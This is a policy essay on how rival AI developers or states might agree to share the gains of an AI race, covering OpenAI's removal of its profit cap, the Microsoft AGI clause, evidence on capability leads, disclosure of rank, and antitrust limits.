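Life insurers can discourage customers from abandoning an agreement, without suing them, by collecting part of the cost of later cover in the early premiums. *The Role of Commitment in Dynamic Contracts* (Hendel and Lizzeri, 2003) studies this practice in American policies. An insurer can commit to future premiums, but a customer can stop paying at any time. Customers who stay healthy can find cheaper cover elsewhere, and if they leave, the insurer is left with those who have become ill. Both sides learn about the customer's health, so the problem is limited enforcement after public news.

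The solution is to charge customers more than their cover costs at first and less later. Suppose cover costs $100 per person in the first year. In the second year, it costs $100 for the half of customers who are still healthy and $300 for the half who have become ill, an average of $200. If the insurer charges $100 and then $200, the healthy customers leave after a year. If it charges $200 and then $100, nobody can find a better price elsewhere, so everyone stays and those who fell ill are protected. Hendel and Lizzeri found that such front-loading was typical, and that policies with more of it retained a healthier group of customers and cost less over the whole period.

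Rival AI developers could pay in advance, for example by leaving a deposit with a neutral party, which would give it to the loser. But a deposit secures only about as much as it is worth. In Forethought's model, each power has 10 units today, but the winner would owe the loser 5,000 under an even split, far more than either could deposit. A winner that can ignore courts might also take the deposit back. Payments that the eventual loser can use before the race ends, such as computing power or technology, are safer.

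Private parties face a legal version of this problem. Forethought notes that most common-law countries generally don't let people sign away income from a contract that doesn't exist yet, and an escrow account can't hold wealth that its owner hasn't received. If governments auctioned future resources, people could bet their present wealth instead, because it would buy a share of those resources. If governments gave the resources away, present wealth might be too small to matter.

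An exchange of shares between rival companies comes closer to the insurers' solution. The companies hand over the shares on the day they sign, and the winner's shares grow in value with its success, so a modest deposit can cover a very large gain. The winner doesn't need to agree again later. It could still reduce what the shares are worth, for example by issuing new ones cheaply to its friends, and the loser would need courts to stop it. Shares protect well against a company that has won a market, but poorly against a state that has won everything, since it could cancel them.

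### OpenAI's cap on investors' returns

No pair of rivals has tested any of these devices in AI, but OpenAI had a rule for sharing very large gains with the public, and what happened to it is well documented. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. In March 2019, it announced a "capped-profit" company, controlled by the nonprofit, because it needed to raise billions of dollars (OpenAI, 2019). The first investors could receive at most 100 times their investment. Anything above investors' and employees' caps would belong to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected that if it succeeded, it would create far more value than it owed investors and employees.

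OpenAI's arrangement gave some protection against a later temptation to break its merge-and-assist pledge. Investors and employees signed agreements that put OpenAI's Charter, which contained the pledge, ahead of their returns. Only board members without a financial stake could vote on payouts where investors' interests conflicted with the mission. But OpenAI also warned in the announcement that it might update the structure as the world changed.

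OpenAI negotiated each later cap separately. Altman apparently said in 2021 that new caps were in single digits, according to the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*. *The Economist* reported in 2023 that a rule change would let the original cap, which limited investors to 100 times their investment, rise. *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter from critics of OpenAI's later plans, quotes Altman telling Congress in May 2023 that profits for investors and employees were "capped by binding legal commitments".

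New investment brought pressure to remove the caps. SiliconANGLE's *Confirming reports, OpenAI details plans to turn into a for-profit company* (2024) reports that investors in a $6.6 billion round could ask for their money back if OpenAI didn't restructure within two years. That December, OpenAI (2024) argued for a new structure, partly to make the nonprofit sustainable. Fortune (2024) quotes the company's explanation that investors, at this scale, "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". OpenAI at first also planned to end the nonprofit's control. Critics, including former employees, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan, and warned that removing the caps might move an enormous amount of wealth from the public to shareholders.

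In May 2025, after talks with both attorneys general, OpenAI decided to keep the nonprofit in control but remove the profit caps. The Information reported that this would satisfy a commitment to investors such as Thrive Capital and SoftBank and reopen the possibility of selling shares to the public. SoftBank had made $22.5 billion conditional on the restructuring, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025).

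OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. Everyone now owns ordinary shares that rise in value together. The foundation also has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The company was worth about $500 billion at the time, so the threshold is around $5 trillion if the number of shares stays the same.

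The public can't calculate exactly what the nonprofit gave up, because OpenAI hasn't published the caps. For illustration, suppose that they added up to $1 trillion and that investors and employees would have collected that amount first:

| Total paid to all owners | Nonprofit's share under the caps | Foundation's share with 26% of the company, without the warrant |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $0 | $26 billion |
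| $1 trillion | $0 | $260 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

With these caps, the foundation gets more than it would have under the old rule if the total is below about $1.35 trillion, and less if it is above. The warrant makes up some of that loss if the company becomes extremely valuable, but OpenAI hasn't said how much. Unlike the foundation's shares, the old rule paid the public only in the case a windfall clause is meant for.

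### Microsoft's AGI clause

A 2019 clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft also depended on extreme success. It would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights once AGI arrived, freeing OpenAI from its biggest investor just when the technology became most valuable.

OpenAI alone could decide when it had achieved AGI, and Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a press report that, under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could earn the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft, or about $100 billion. Microsoft's rights would therefore have lasted until OpenAI's systems could earn that much.

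OpenAI and Microsoft revised the clause on the day the restructuring closed. Under the terms OpenAI (2025) published, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would now last until 2032 and include models developed after AGI. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI. In exchange, OpenAI could develop some products with other companies, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power.

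In February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said that these terms hadn't changed, but two months later they did. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that its payments to Microsoft would continue until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total limit. The rate stays at 20% of revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, a news report. Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032 but no longer has exclusive rights. OpenAI cited the need for simplicity, flexibility and certainty, but there was also a commercial reason. Amazon had planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and Directions on Microsoft (2026), which analyses Microsoft's business, reports that Microsoft had hinted it might dispute the deal.

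A fixed date and a limit make the contract much less vulnerable to news. At least for the payments, neither company now gains from arguing that AGI has or hasn't arrived. But the contract also no longer shifts rights away from Microsoft if OpenAI is extremely successful.

### Did OpenAI loosen the rule because large gains looked likely?

The timing fits, because OpenAI dropped the cap at about the time it would have begun to cost investors money. It had adopted the cap when a hundredfold return was a distant prospect. By the spring of 2025, investors valued the company at $300 billion, so anyone who had bought in at a valuation of $3 billion or less was at or near the cap, ignoring dilution by later investors.

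OpenAI gives a different explanation. In a letter to employees, which OpenAI (2025) published in May, Altman wrote that the capped structure made sense when it looked as though there might be "one dominant AGI effort", but not with many great AGI companies, and that making AI widely available would take hundreds of billions of dollars and perhaps trillions. He also told Fortune (2025) that demand had been much higher than expected. Bret Taylor, the board chair, said in the October announcement that the nonprofit would now have a route to major resources before AGI arrives.

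If Altman is right that no company will dominate, OpenAI's chance of an overwhelming win had fallen, and the nonprofit exchanged its claim for one more likely to pay out. That would be a sensible trade for a risk-averse charity. This explanation is hard to separate from the suspicious one, though, because investors were willing to put in tens of billions of dollars because they expected large gains, and investors who expect large gains mind a cap most.

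Investors made new money depend on a change in the rule, which they could do because OpenAI's rivals offered ordinary shares. They don't seem to have broken any promise, since they owed the nonprofit nothing until they reached their caps. The outcome is close to that of a limited-enforcement model, where if one party's alternatives improve, the others accept a smaller payment to keep it in the agreement. A court had little to enforce, because the party that would have received the excess returns agreed to the change.

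That party wasn't very independent of the company. The nonprofit's board controlled the company throughout, and after the restructuring all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. The attorneys general were the main outsiders with the power to object. After they became involved, the nonprofit kept its control but lost its claim to everything above the caps. The separate body that O'Keefe and colleagues want to receive windfall donations would be a party to the contract, so it could refuse to let a company out of its promise. But it might also agree to a change if the company said it could no longer raise money without one, and it could be right to, since a share of the profits isn't worth much if the company can't afford to compete.

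## How much is known about who will win, and whether to sign or disclose first

Early news can spoil a sharing agreement only if the result of the race is still in doubt. Public data show fairly well who leads today, but they are much less useful for predicting who will win.

### What leading today predicts

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Seventeen models then took the lead between February 2024 and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks, and none kept it for 100 days.

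At that rate, the top model would change about 15 times in two years. If two companies are competing and each new top model has a 90% chance of coming from the company that already leads, today's leader has only about a 52% chance of being ahead after 15 changes. This assumes that neither company has a lasting advantage, but OpenAI may have had one. Five of the six longest leads belonged to its models, and two of those models, o1-mini and o1, came one after the other, so OpenAI led for 194 days straight.

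The top scores are also often too close to show which model is ahead. In June 2026, the news site ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 161 points, one more than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. A later table from Epoch puts GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3 points, but each score has a margin of error of several points.

The order of countries has been much more stable. Epoch AI found that every model to take first place from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. The gap looks similar in more recent scores. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, released in May 2026, scored about the same as Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released six months earlier.

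This is good evidence that the United States is the favourite. But a seven-month lead settles the contest only if AI improves so much in that time that the leader can stop others from catching up. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that the country that built AGI first would still have to turn it into wealth and power, and that this might sometimes be unworkable. It also warns that AGI might arrive gradually or without outsiders noticing. In that case, there might never be a day when everyone learns who has won, and the odds would instead change gradually.

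Another useful measure is how long a leader's abilities stay exclusive. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, compare models that companies keep on their own servers with "open-weight" models that anyone can download. The best open models have trailed by four months on average since January 2026, slightly longer than the three months Epoch found in October 2025. A leader can therefore expect others to match any particular ability fairly soon. This limits what it can earn by being first, and so the losses its rivals need to insure against, unless it can use those four months to do something they can't undo.

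Computing power predicts rank less well than one might expect. Epoch speculatively estimates that xAI used about eight times as much computation to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5. The models came out within a month of each other in mid-2025, and GPT-5 scored higher. Nine months later, DeepSeek's V4 Pro beat Grok 4 with about a fiftieth of Grok 4's training computation. But developers also need chips to run experiments and serve customers, so total capacity probably matters more for the next few years than these comparisons suggest.

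Revenue shows who can afford those chips. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's revenue had caught up with OpenAI's, and that Anthropic's growth might now slow to the industry's rate. OpenAI's large revenue lead didn't last, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on Anthropic's recent growth to predict who will win.

The race between companies looks open. The evidence favours one side in the race between the United States and China, but probably not by enough to rule out a deal, because most of the surplus in Forethought's model remains until one side is nearly certain to win.

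### Evidence that one developer is pulling away

The news most likely to settle who will win is that one developer is speeding up its research with its own AI more than its rivals are with theirs. Bostrom and colleagues describe a route to a decisive lead, and this speedup could be its first stage.

*Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led under 1% of the company's AI R&D work in February 2026 and 26% in August. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Even if the ratings are accurate, Claude could lead a quarter of the work without making research a quarter faster, because the tasks it leads may be the easier ones and people have to check the results.

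METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measured the speed of progress more directly. It worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and had access to scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and training, and interviews with staff. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After allowing for other uncertainties, it put the figure between 1.3 and 3. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, and thought growth in computing power didn't explain the speed-up.

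METR listed several reasons to doubt its estimate. Its measure relies on tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. The estimate could also be too low if Anthropic soon automates more of its research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgement more than usual.

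Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, some said that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. This doesn't necessarily contradict METR. If AI did half of the work 12 times as fast and the other half took as long as before, the work overall would go about 1.85 times as fast. But staff estimates are weak evidence. In a review of an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of automated research, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's staff survey revealed little, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. In 2025, METR found that experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster when the tools had slowed them down by 19%.

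Speeding up makes a lead permanent only if rivals don't speed up too. Suppose Anthropic is ahead by an amount of progress that used to take two months, and now moves 1.9 times as fast as before. If its rival still moves at the old speed, the rival will be nearly 13 months behind after a year. If the rival now moves 1.7 times as fast as before, it will need less than three months to reach where Anthropic was at the end of that year. METR's estimate covers only Anthropic, so we can't tell from it which case is closer to the truth.

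Other evidence suggests that several developers have sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which many developers now build. Todd thought an acceleration driven by Anthropic might be starting but that it was too early to tell, because the company's Mythos model was a single data point and an unusually large increase in training computation might explain it. In June 2026, eight months into the period METR measured, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored almost the same on Epoch's index.

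Anthropic's explanation for the redactions is another reason to doubt that the lead is permanent. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. If he is right, rivals could copy at least part of what Anthropic is doing. They might also work it out for themselves. The evidence for a permanent lead would be more convincing if a gap on independent tests kept widening over several releases while rivals had the same methods and similar computing power.

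### Whether to withhold news about rank

If a developer did obtain such evidence, publishing it would end any chance of an equal deal. If the evidence showed only that two rivals were close, publishing it could also lead them to neglect safety, which Emery-Xu and colleagues expect when a small lead nearly decides the race. The developer therefore has reasons to keep the evidence private, but its own knowledge of it can be enough to prevent an agreement.

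Suppose A and B each test their own system and see only their own score. Whoever has the higher score will win, and each score is equally likely to fall at any percentile. A developer at the 70th percentile therefore thinks it has a 70% chance of winning. With the earlier payoffs of 100 and 25 units, an equal split beats racing only for a developer whose chance of winning is below about 58%, so developers above about the 58th percentile refuse to sign.

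But then a developer at the 50th percentile knows it will have a deal only if its rival is below the 58th. In that case it has an 86% chance of winning, so it refuses too. The strongest remaining developer then refuses for the same reason, and so on until nobody signs. No smaller payment would solve the problem.

The result changes if the higher scorer often doesn't win. If it wins no more than 58% of the time, everyone will accept an equal split, and if it wins less than two-thirds of the time, everyone will accept some smaller payment. Frequent changes of leader therefore help agreements, because a developer can learn little from its private results about who will win. If leads start to last, those results will become a better guide to the winner, and keeping them secret will no longer protect a deal.

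Secrecy also has drawbacks unrelated to insurance. Public news can be worth having if people can act on it, as Hirshleifer's example of investing in the right corn showed. Regulators need capability data to decide which precautions to require, outside evaluators need it to check developers' claims, and investors need it too. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, and American securities law limits what a company can leave out when it does so.

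A developer also cannot hide much about a model it has released, since anyone with access can test it. A policy of withholding rank would therefore apply mainly to unreleased systems and the speed of research, which outsiders find hardest to learn about. No rivals are known to be negotiating a sharing agreement, so the public would go without this information now to protect a deal that might never exist. Withholding makes more sense for a few weeks while specific parties negotiate terms.

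### Publishing the danger but not the leader

Rivals can recognize a shared danger without knowing who is ahead. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two identical countries that each choose between developing AGI at a normal pace and going faster by neglecting precautions. One of them will get there first and gain more than the other. If that advantage outweighs the perceived risks, both countries are likely to go faster. If the risks outweigh the advantage, both may still go faster, but cooperation becomes more stable. Abraham and colleagues expect the race to continue until countries find ways to coordinate based on common knowledge of the global risks, meaning that each side knows the risks and knows that the other does too.

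An independent evaluator could try to provide this by testing every developer's systems and announcing only that at least one of them had crossed a dangerous threshold. Whether that would conceal the leader depends on the number of developers. Suppose each has a 20% chance of having such a system. If there are only two developers, one that hasn't crossed the threshold knows that its rival has. With five, it can only raise its estimate for each of the other four from 20% to about 34%. Anonymous reporting might therefore work among American companies, but it couldn't hide much between the United States and China if each government already knew what its own companies could do.

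Regulators and the affected developer's customers would still need to know whose system was dangerous. The evaluator could tell regulators in confidence. It would also need strict rules against trading on what it knew, since in Hirshleifer's analysis someone with secret information has good reason to buy before publishing it. Customers would be harder to protect without revealing the developer's name.

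METR already publishes judgements about Anthropic that draw on evidence the public doesn't see. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on a confidential document that included results from Anthropic's internal monitoring, and on five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its report. But the November report revealed the speed of Anthropic's progress, which hints at its rank, and withheld the explanation. Knowing the speed helps outsiders judge how quickly the risks are growing, but for rivals who hope to sign an agreement, it would be better to reveal the dangers first and the speed later.

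Another option is to announce a date for publishing everything and have the rivals sign before then. An evaluator could test all the developers' systems, seal the comparison and release it after the signing deadline, much as crop insurers stop selling policies before the summer's weather is known. METR took almost three months from the start of its work to publication, which might be long enough to negotiate a simple agreement. A fixed date might also help overly optimistic parties reach agreement, since in Yildiz's models they tend to settle just before a deadline.

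Even if the comparison is sealed, each developer still knows its own scores. The scheme would work only if the test measured something the developers hadn't already measured themselves, or if the outcome depended heavily on luck. The parties would also have to promise not to leave after reading the results, and an evaluator has no power to enforce that promise.

### What competition law allows

Rival companies would have to talk to each other to arrange any of this. On 12 September 2026, Amodei asked for a waiver from competition law so that developers could discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026). By early October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption,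 according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026).

American officials have been sceptical. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the companies would use the two to keep competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse and propose ways to structure safety talks without one. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that the law doesn't prohibit genuine cooperation on safety, so no exemption is needed. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, has offered to meet any developer with a concern.

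Woodward alluded to a 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity as a possible model. In it, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that companies were unlikely to break competition law by sharing technical information about threats, such as the signs of an attack, as distinct from prices, costs, output or business plans. Warning a rival about a dangerous behaviour in AI systems seems much like warning it about a computer virus. But according to Mondaq, the statement doesn't necessarily cover coordination on capabilities, the pace of development or the timing of releases. Reporting a danger without revealing how the developers rank would therefore probably be legal, particularly if each company dealt only with the evaluator.

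An agreement to hide rank would be much riskier. A company can usually decide by itself not to publish a result, but when competitors decide this jointly, customers lose information they could use to choose between them. In 1986, the US Supreme Court upheld a ruling against a group of Indiana dentists who had jointly refused to send X-rays to their patients' insurers, though the dentists had said they were protecting patients' health. European law can also be strict about agreements on technology. *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* (Loupia, 2026) mentions carmakers that agreed not to clean diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. The European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for this in 2021.

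Signing a benefit-sharing agreement before a disclosure also raises an antitrust problem, because the companies would be tying their profits together as well as exchanging information. A 1993 American law reduces the antitrust damages that registered joint research and production ventures can face, but *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, finds that it only partially protects agreements on pace. Splitting the proceeds of a race would be even further from what Congress intended.

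Companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. The department normally publishes the request and its reply, and the reply would probably take months, during which news about the race would keep arriving. The department has also reportedly considered issuing new guidance. In mid-November 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether a coordinated slowdown counted as ordinary safety cooperation or needed special protection. Until someone settles that question, companies are safest if each makes its own pledge to a third party, such as a windfall clause, without consulting its rivals.

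### The risk of signing too early

Waiting gives the parties time to understand what they are giving up. Forethought distinguishes regret about an outcome, which any insurance can cause, from regret about a decision. The Russians who sold their vouchers cheaply in the 1990s would have seen at the time that selling was a mistake, if they had understood what the vouchers were worth. Such a mistake does more harm if AI replaces most human work, because people who give away their claim to the new wealth won't be able to earn it back.

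The vouchers are an imperfect comparison with a resource-sharing treaty, though. People who sold them exchanged an unknown amount for a fixed sum, so the more the shares turned out to be worth, the worse the bargain. Two rival states that promise each other a tenth of their gains if they win don't need to know how big the prize will be, because the payment and the protection both grow in proportion to it. The comparison fits better if a poorer country sells its claim on future AI income for cash or computing power today.

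A state could still misjudge its own odds, or discover later that it strongly objects to how its rival uses its share. An early treaty would also affect people who aren't parties to it. Forethought's basic case for voluntary deals is that everyone who signs expects to gain and nobody else is hurt, which is doubtful if two powers divide almost all future resources and other countries get no say. Forethought answers that power would still be less concentrated than if one state held it all. People could compare the two systems, and a single autocrat would have less chance of imposing their values on everyone.

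Forethought suggests several safeguards, mostly with individuals in mind. The one that transfers best to rival states is a cap on how much of their future resources people can promise away, such as 10%. In its model of a race for 10,000 units, suppose that the winner pays the loser a fixed share of the total. With logarithmic utility, small promises provide a lot of insurance:

| Share of the total that the winner pays | Each side's certainty equivalent at even odds | Highest chance of winning at which a side would still sign |
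|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | Not applicable |
| 5% | 2,180 | 99% |
| 10% | 3,000 | 98% |
| 25% | 4,330 | 96% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 92% |

A 10% cap keeps about three-fifths of the benefit of an equal split, and the winner never gives up more than a tenth of the total. It also leaves more time to sign, because even a favourite with a 98% chance of winning would accept it. But the loser gets much less than under an equal split. The share of the benefit kept also depends on attitudes to risk. With A and B's square-root utility and payoffs of 100 and 25, a promise of 10 units keeps about half of the benefit of an equal split.

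Voiding rules would let a judge cancel an agreement that one party had clearly misjudged, given the information available when it signed. Courts already release people from contracts for duress, serious mistakes or extremely unfair terms, but not usually for poor judgement. Forethought proposes broader grounds, and suggests that the parties could agree in advance to let a future AI model decide. But the winner will always have a reason to claim that it misunderstood the deal, and the more likely such a claim is to succeed, the less insurance the loser has. If the rivals are AI developers, one of them may have built the AI judge, and the United States and China would struggle to agree on a model that neither could influence.

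Forethought also considers requiring people to pass a test of understanding before they sign. People have long disagreed about how far to protect others from their own choices, and nobody could impose such a test on a government. The nearest equivalent is ratification by a parliament, which gives more people a chance to find mistakes. Ratification also takes time, so news that makes the side that is ahead reluctant to commit might arrive before the vote.

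An expiry date limits how long a bad agreement can last, but the stronger side can insist on better terms at renewal. Expiry works best against mistakes that the parties will discover soon, and gives little protection against a rival that is slowly pulling ahead. A voiding rule can last as long as the agreement, but it depends on a judge whom a decisive winner could ignore.

Forethought recommends gradually allowing the most promising early deals, with safeguards. It is most enthusiastic about deals between major powers, although it thinks these would be the hardest to bring about. The table above supports starting with a small payment and agreeing to larger ones later if the odds stay close.
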